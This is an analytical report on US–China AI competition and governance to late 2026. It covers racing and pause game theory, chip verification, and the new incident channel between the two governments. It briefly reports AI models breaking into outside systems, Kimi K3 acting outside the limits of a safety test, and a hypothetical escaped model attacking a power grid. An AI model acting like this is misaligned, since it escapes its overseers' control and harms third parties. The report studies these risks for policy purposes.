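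### Procurement limits and the position in December 2026

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the administration had neither banned these models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Companies had meanwhile begun to defend themselves. Anthropic reported that new restrictions had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for government intervention.

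Congress was considering narrower limits on what the government may buy. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

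Rules on derived models could affect many American companies. A firm that fine-tuned Qwen for its accounting software could not sell that software to the Pentagon, even if it had removed every fault it could find. It might keep two versions of the software or give up the Chinese model. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company may not know which models produced the data its supplier used for training.

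By December the government was putting more pressure on the development of Chinese models than on their use. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure from the November rule on rented chips and American labs' measures against distillation. In early December Congress was weighing further chip controls in the defence bill. None of these measures required safety tests for Chinese or American open-weight models, and private American companies could still legally download and use Chinese models.

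## When mutual restraint between rivals can hold

Washington and Beijing can each restrict their own country's AI models, but neither can make the other's developers slow down. A joint pause in frontier development would have to suit both governments, and each would need some way to tell whether the other was keeping to it. The models in this section mostly deal with whether a developer races at all, whereas the race models described earlier deal with how careful it is while racing.

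### Two dilemmas from one set of payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Which dilemma describes AI competition depends largely on how dangerous the two governments believe a race would be.

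Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, a joint pause is worth 5 to each, and falling behind is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both states 50. One state racing alone causes a catastrophe with probability p. Two racing states cause one with probability 1.5p, and each has an even chance of winning if nothing goes wrong. A state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
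| Pause | 5 | −50p |
| Race | 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p | 5(1 − 1.5p) − 50 × 1.5p = 5 − 82.5p |

Against a rival that pauses, racing pays if p is below 8.3 percent. Against a rival that races, it pays if p is below 15.4 percent. Three values of p show the three possible situations:

| Risk from one racer (p) | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
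| 5% | 5 or 7 | −2.5 or 0.9 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% | 5 or 2.8 | −6 or −4.9 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 5 or −2 | −10 or −11.5 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and expect 0.9 each, though they would expect 5 each if both paused. The second is a trust dilemma, in which joint racing and a joint pause are both stable. The third row has no dilemma, because racing adds to the danger and a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

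In the middle range, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is at least (5 − 32.5p)/(27.5p), where p is the risk it perceives. That threshold is 84 percent when p is 9 percent, 64 percent when p is 10 percent and 33 percent when p is 12 percent. A small change in perceived risk therefore greatly changes how much trust an agreement needs. The two governments also need to have roughly similar estimates of the risk. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 12 percent, the first will race, and the second will expect this and race too.

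If a state feared losing more, so that falling behind were worth −10 instead of 0, the lower threshold would stay at 8.3 percent but the upper one would rise to 28.6 percent. The state could still be willing to join a pause, but it would be much less willing to pause alone, so it would depend more on being able to check what its rival was doing.

### When restraint serves both states

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. According to the paper, the usual reason for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also implies that the race is more dangerous. If the winner would gain such an advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the leading country's data centres before its project succeeds. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving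 little time to learn how to control it, and the few people in charge could seize power at home.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but the paper's definition of a trust dilemma requires the reverse.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. Their conclusion depends on how little a lone racer gains. In the earlier example, with a risk of 9 percent, a one-in-nine chance would be far too low.

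Racing can be rational. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Inspections could change that decision by bringing its estimate of the Chinese risk below 10 percent, even if they could not prove that China was holding back.

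Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the effect of a lead. Each of two states either pauses completely or races, and a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. A state joins a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is σ. A second formula gives the cost at which a state pauses even though its rival races. With W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ at 0.1, the two formulas give these thresholds:

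| The state's position | Joins a rival's pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Any value | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the earlier example, a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, so two level states also face a trust dilemma here. The bottom row counts against the argument that a long American lead would make China more willing to accept limits. A follower expects to lose even if both sides pause, so it gives up little by gambling. Letting it share in the benefits would make it more willing to pause. If W were 0.7, a state 0.2 behind would join a pause once a catastrophe was 2.2 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 3.6 times.

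Roussel and colleagues think that people now expect more harm from losing control of AI than they used to, and cite expert statements, safety summits, new government institutes and opinion polls. The polls are American, and none of this evidence shows what Chinese leaders believe. Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Sceptics of a moratorium note that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plan is not necessarily the state's.

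### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

The model of a "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a much bleaker result, in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when states deploy. Two states are close to deploying an AI worth V to whoever is first. It works safely with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. Deployment itself costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

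deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Suppose V is 100, π is 60 percent, D is 500 and I is 10. The state that deploys first expects −150 and the other expects −200, so both race to deploy first even though each expects a heavy loss. If D were ten times as large, they would expect −1,950 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 50.

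A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, so those who believe they are the responsible side can be the hardest to restrain. If the state thinks its rival's system has only a 50 percent chance of working safely, coming second is worth −250, and the advantage of going first doubles to 100.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not, in which case restraint prevents nothing. In the earlier example, if two racers are no more dangerous than one, racing is likewise the best reply to a racing rival at any risk below 100 percent. But a joint pause is still stable when the risk is above 8.3 percent, because neither state causes the disaster if both pause. The pre-emption model excludes a joint pause because it starts with the race already under way. In a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon,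 by contrast, states choose before the race begins, and a large enough shared danger can make cooperation stable.

The two results are compatible. Shared danger may keep two states from starting a race but fail to stop them once each expects the other to deploy, which is a reason to negotiate early. In the pre-emption model, verification would reduce tension early on by showing that a rival is far from success, but could cause panic near the end by showing a lagging state that it is about to lose. The proposed remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the second state would need about 49 percent of it before neither had a reason to deploy too early. A state that had just gained dominance over its rival could easily break a promise to share.

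### Hidden progress and the problem of stopping first

The models so far treat restraint as a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms slow down or speed up at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full development speed. α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Joint restraint becomes possible when the hazard of racing reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing stops being stable above (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With faster safety research, at a g of 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

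Secrecy matters most between the two thresholds, where each firm holds back only because its rival would otherwise respond. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. With g at 0.5, a six-week delay, as with Mythos Preview, would give it a lead of three weeks of full-speed progress. Restraint holds if the delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who work inside a company and can report on models it has not released. Below the lower threshold, openness about progress does not help, because both firms prefer to race.

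Faster monitoring can sometimes make mutual restraint less likely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that suspect each other of being the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, whereas if it is high, two rational firms almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels either can happen, and faster monitoring can at first make early stopping less likely. This is because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and the rival can reason the same way. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

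Much of the difference between the two papers comes from whether a firm can undo a pause. If stopping is permanent, the first to stop takes a large risk. Governments could reduce that risk by stopping on the same day and agreeing that either may resume at once if the other cheats.

### How long a pause could last

Even a pause that both sides want may become harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

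In a joint pause, both countries stop advancing their models but keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it started. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the beginning of the pause and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's main calculation, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

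| Terms of the agreement | How long voluntary cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any of these periods. The problem is worse when rivals have equal computing power, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Nearly level rivals might therefore find a pause easier to agree on, by Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, but harder to maintain.

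The exact dates are unreliable, since Gan assumes the two countries' payoffs and a doubling of computing power every six months. The mechanism is more credible. An agreement that also limited new chips would delay those dates, although secret improvements in algorithms would still bring them forward.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips in monitored data centres, making sure that new chips go to such centres, and finding hidden chips.

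To verify what a data centre has declared, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut off. To rule out hidden rooms full of chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would also have inspectors check the building against its design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

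The second task is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms produce high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. An inspector at each factory could record every new AI chip and track it to its destination.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has located the data centres that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and it has traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, though not necessarily to a building. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but could miss smaller ones. A state that hid 1 percent of the world's chips would need about 20 sites of that size.

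A large training run in a single place is the easiest violation to catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could divide the run among many small data centres or disguise it as the routine answering of users' requests. One promising countermeasure is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need much faster connections than answering users does. Even so, inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

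### What stays out of sight

Counting chips does not show how efficiently a laboratory uses them. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After four years the run would need 6,250 chips, which satellites could easily miss. If distillation from a stronger model also saved two-thirds of the computing, the run would need about 8,300 chips after two years. A treaty with a fixed limit on chips would therefore restrict dangerous training less each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

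Governments could try to restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including methods for finding covert projects and for monitoring laboratories that have declared high-risk work. Most treaty proposals focus on computing hardware instead. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven include inspections of data centres, but only two include tracking where AI researchers work.

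A model that already exists is the hardest thing for inspectors to find, because even one as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that a country had trained no large models since the agreement began, but not that it had declared every model it already had.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman found that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes a country's defences. A limit on all military AI would probably fail for this reason, since armies and companies use much the same models. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, think superintelligence would be easier to control because it would need the very largest data centres, and a state could keep its military systems elsewhere. They accept that this argument weakens if smaller or scattered data centres become sufficient.

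### Actors whom no treaty binds

A treaty between two states depends on each side's threat to race if the other does. That threat does not deter a criminal group or a company in a third country, because neither has a frontier programme or takes part in the negotiations. This hardly matters with closed models, since outsiders have nothing to build on. Once a developer publishes a frontier model's weights, outsiders can build on it without a large training run, so an agreement about such runs would not cover them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that verification focused on AI chips would no longer work if networks of thousands of consumer devices could train dangerous models.

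A lasting pause would therefore need a common rule on publishing weights that took effect before either side released a model both considered too dangerous. Such a rule would restrict China more, because its labs publish far more of their best models. The United States would probably have to offer something in return.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

Rivals who want to avoid a disaster have reason to warn each other, but a warning can also make a rival hurry. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability in its own AI system. A public warning helps defenders prepare. But advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a competitor that hears the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if rivals speed up, so they stay silent more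 often.

Rewarding laboratories for warnings can make the problem worse. In an illustrative case, 60 percent of laboratories with dangerous findings are well advanced, and a competitor accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the reporting laboratory is well advanced is at least 50 percent. With suitable costs, Ding's formulas imply that laboratories report 12 percent of their dangerous findings and that the competitor accelerates after a quarter of the reports. If the reward for reporting doubles, laboratories report 24 percent, but the competitor accelerates after half of the reports, so accelerations quadruple. A regulator who looked only at the number and technical content of the reports would see an improvement.

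In the model, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident even without payments. A laboratory whose only reason to report is to prevent an accident will do so only if the added protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Using a confidential channel alongside public warnings also makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public one.

Some evidence suggests that developers react this way. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. The December 2026 statement about weaknesses in cryptography carries a similar risk because it revealed to every foreign intelligence service that AI can find such flaws.

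### Safety work that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that Americans and Chinese already cooperate on AI, and compares the risks of cooperating in four areas of safety research. The comparison is useful because some safety research is riskier to share than the rest. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product or weapon. Detailed tests for biological dangers could show a hostile reader which abilities to develop.

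Verification tools are probably the best place for rivals to start working together. Both sides need to trust the cameras, seals and software that inspectors would use, which is a good reason to design them jointly, and these tools do little to make a model more capable. The same is true of a common format for reporting accidents and of procedures for shutting down a model that has escaped.

### Proposals for an international agency

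The most developed plan for an agency is modelled on the governance of nuclear energy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check that governments were properly supervising frontier training. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

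The comparison with nuclear energy is stronger than it may seem. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Access to chips is also a reward the agency could withdraw, so most countries have a reason to accept inspections.

The reward, access to the best chips, is least suited to China, the country that matters most. The United States already denies China these chips, so Washington would have to offer them in exchange for inspections, and Beijing might refuse to depend on a supplier that has cut it off before. Belfield's separate proposal for a joint American and allied AI project leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage. This order is politically easier, but the two leading powers would still be racing until then. The chips-for-inspections plan also assumes that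 frontier models will continue to need enormous data centres, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

The first two countries could start a pause with a small joint inspectorate. An agency would be more useful for bringing in third countries. Timing is the greater difficulty, because Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the pauses in Gan's calculations last less than three years. So governments would need the chip registry, trained inspectors and trusted equipment before a pause began. The registry is the easiest of these to justify now, because the United States could also use it to catch smugglers.

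## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They had not publicly promised to slow development, to keep the weights of dangerous models private or to let inspectors into data centres. A verified pause of the kind researchers have modelled is therefore still a long way off.

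### The Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

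On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest position they share on military AI. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a false alarm from an AI system could still mislead the person who decides. It included no way to check compliance. It probably required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine.

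### From Beijing to the incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, describes this as an agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details. The summit as a whole was similarly vague. According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, both sides claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

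The first specific proposal came on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Washington had also reportedly planned to ask AI labs in both countries to share information about threats. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", as quoted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). China's public response was vaguer. The state news agency's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described candid exchanges but, according to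 Stanciuc, did not address the American proposal.

Four days later Xi was at the White House. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi called for AI safeguards at the meeting (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

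Late that evening the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China confirmed both the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

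### Shenzhen and human control of military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides were expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences.

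Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the guardrails don't bind either country, but this was still a change from September, when Trump had expected none.

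Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC the next day. He said the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because Xinhua doesn't mention military decisions and presents the remark as Xi's own, not as an agreement between the two leaders. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship in general.

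If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also much less firm, because only one side has described it and nobody has published a text. Its scope is unclear, since Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of major ones. The word "involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who approves each target or one who launches 80 drones that then choose their own targets. Even a precise rule would be hard to verify, since an army could switch a weapon from human approval to automatic operation by changing its software.

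### How the official statements differ

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both September statements. The table shows them alongside what each side said in November.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
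| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | The same |
| Safeguards discussed in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordination against safety risks, with AI under human control |
| Military decisions | Humans involved in major ones, according to Bessent | Not mentioned in Xinhua's account |

The September statements from the United States and China match on everything of substance, but they use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's statement, however, used "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if the dialogue ever produces rules, because a rule on superintelligence, as researchers usually use the word, would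 not cover today's models.

The dates also differ slightly. It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which both governments could count as the November exchange, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate meeting of officials or experts.

### What counts as an incident

Each government has published only one sentence on the terms for the channel. Berkowitz points out that these terms leave unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. They also name no office to receive a warning, set no deadline for sending one and provide no way to check whether it is true or complete.

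The lack of a threshold is the most serious gap, because governments can easily disagree about what to report. Three events from 2026 show the difficulty:

| Event | Reason to report it | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Models attacked outside systems without a person directing them | The victim was in effect a domestic one, and a report would reveal the models' skills |
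| Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the limits of a safety test | A developer briefly lost control of a capable model | It may have harmed nobody abroad |
| American labs found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | The weaknesses could expose secrets in both countries | Intelligence agencies could exploit them |

Bessent's phrase "national security" would most clearly cover the third event, but a government would be least willing to discuss that one with a rival. The first two might fall below the threshold, although the countries' interests overlap most in accidents of that kind. An agreement could avoid some of these problems by listing events that always require a report, such as a model breaking into the other country's systems.

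### What a warning can achieve

The channel would be most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and estimate a 30 percent chance that somebody ordered it. American officials then call to say it was an accident.

How much the call should reassure Beijing depends on how often Washington would lie. If Washington would report every accident but also pass off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, the call should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 30 to 18 percent (0.15/0.85). If Washington would always claim an accident, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. If the call came with technical records that Washington could forge for only one deliberate attack in ten, the estimate should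 fall to 4 percent.

Evidence makes a warning much more valuable, but records that prove a model acted on its own would also reveal to the other country what the model can do and perhaps how to copy it. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of records to share, such as the times of the intrusion, the addresses it came from and the steps needed to stop it. A warning could still limit the damage even if Beijing doubted the explanation, because Chinese engineers could check whether the suggested remedy worked.

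### What earlier hotlines did

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was actually a text link. The two governments set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israel attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American warplanes were flying to the ship's aid, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war.

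The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit any weapons or require either country to report anything, and both went on building up their nuclear arsenals. In a separate agreement in 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised advance notice of missile tests that would cross their own borders in the other's direction. The AI channel resembles the hotline, but the United States and China have not yet made promises like those of 1971.

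Washington and Beijing already have hotlines, including one between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but these have failed when one side did not want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. Governments can refuse calls to show anger, so a hotline is least reliable in the kind of crisis it was built for.

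An AI channel may need to work faster than the older ones, because a model that is breaking into computers can do a lot of damage while officials wait for permission to answer. It would probably work better between technical staff on duty at all hours than between ministers. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That hope is reasonable, but neither government has said who would staff the channel.

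### Why chip controls stayed out

Greer said that the New York talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Greer gave no reason in his reported comments, but Bessent suggested one in November by calling the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this would see loosening the controls as a bad trade, because the United States would give up a protection it controls in return for safety promises it cannot check.

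Excluding technology restrictions probably made it easier to start. Chinese complaints about them had taken up part of the Geneva meeting, and the two countries can warn each other about escaped models without agreeing on processor sales.

But it also left Washington with little to offer. In the trade talks, each side proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The AI talks had no such exchange, so China had no material reason to accept anything it did not already want. Offering more of the chips that Washington already allows might not have helped much, since Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence. To get a burdensome commitment, such as tests before Chinese labs publish weights, the United States might have to offer better chips or manufacturing equipment, which it is least willing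 to sell.

The controls affected the talks even though they were not on the agenda. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its rule on rented chips. The meeting went ahead, which suggests that Beijing valued the wider relationship enough to accept the timing. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

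### The arguments for and against talking

Former American officials have defended the dialogue as serving the national interest. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that the United States learns from talks where Chinese AI is going and where it has succeeded and failed. Chu called this "self-preservation", and asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

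This argument may persuade Americans who distrust China, but it is a poor basis for cooperation. If Chinese officials think their counterparts have come to look for weaknesses, they will say less, particularly about accidents. Shared testing methods are a better subject, since both sides can learn from them without describing any particular model's faults.

Sceptics expect little from Beijing and worry about what Washington might give away. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, predicted few major announcements. It recommended treating the summit as a check on earlier commitments and urged the administration to avoid strategic concessions. In line with that advice, the United States conceded nothing important on AI, so the worry about concessions has little force here. However, it also obtained nothing that would limit Chinese models.

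The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* accepts that past talks produced mostly frustration and that the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models. It still argues for building channels now because both countries will need them as the dangers become harder to ignore. This is the stronger position, as long as officials do not present a channel as protection in itself. A channel takes little effort to set up, and neither side would have time to agree on contacts and procedures during an emergency.

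### Trump's and Xi's public positions

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump was concerned regulation could hamper innovation. Trump has also argued that slowing down would help China catch up.

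Trump's opposition to global rules and Xi's call for coordination are closer than they appear. Trump could oppose global rules and still accept an agreement between two countries, and his own administration has restricted American models it thought dangerous. Xi's call committed China to nothing specific. Because China is behind, it would also lose less from a limit on the most capable models. Whether it accepts limits on something in which it leads, such as the release of capable open-weight models, would be a better test of its intentions.

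Each side has also suspected that safety warnings are a trick by the other. ChinaTechNews reports that in September, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Both governments later softened their language, but the suspicion shows how easily either could misread a proposal to slow down.

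### Whether competition helped or limited cooperation

Rivalry may have made the talks necessary. Each country now has models that could harm the other by accident or in the hands of criminals, and neither can control the other's developers. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Chow reports that worries in both capitals grew after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the leaders agreed to new talks the following month. Over the summer, American models broke into outside systems and Kimi K3 exceeded the limits of a test. The United States then proposed a system for reporting such incidents.

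According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. This explanation also treats competition as the cause of the talks, but Washington's motive would be fear of losing rather than fear of accidents.

AI may instead have benefited from a general improvement in relations that had other causes, and timing alone cannot rule this out. The officials who negotiated the incident channel were mainly responsible for trade and finance, and the leaders' three meetings between May and November also dealt with trade. If the dialogue does depend on the broader relationship, it could end with the next trade dispute, much as China has suspended military talks in the past.

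The opposing view is that competition limited the talks to measures that required no sacrifice, and the terms support this view well. Neither country has to delay a model, reveal how one works or give up any chips. Even the reported understanding on military decisions calls for something that commanders in both countries probably want anyway. The terms leave out everything that might affect which country leads in AI, including chips, the pace of development and the release of weights.

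The two views are compatible, since rivals may talk because they fear accidents but promise little because they fear falling behind. There is better evidence for how little they have promised than for why they talk, because the terms are public and the leaders' reasons are not. That assessment would change if one government acted at the expense of its own position, for example by warning the other about a dangerous fault in its own best model before anyone else had found it.

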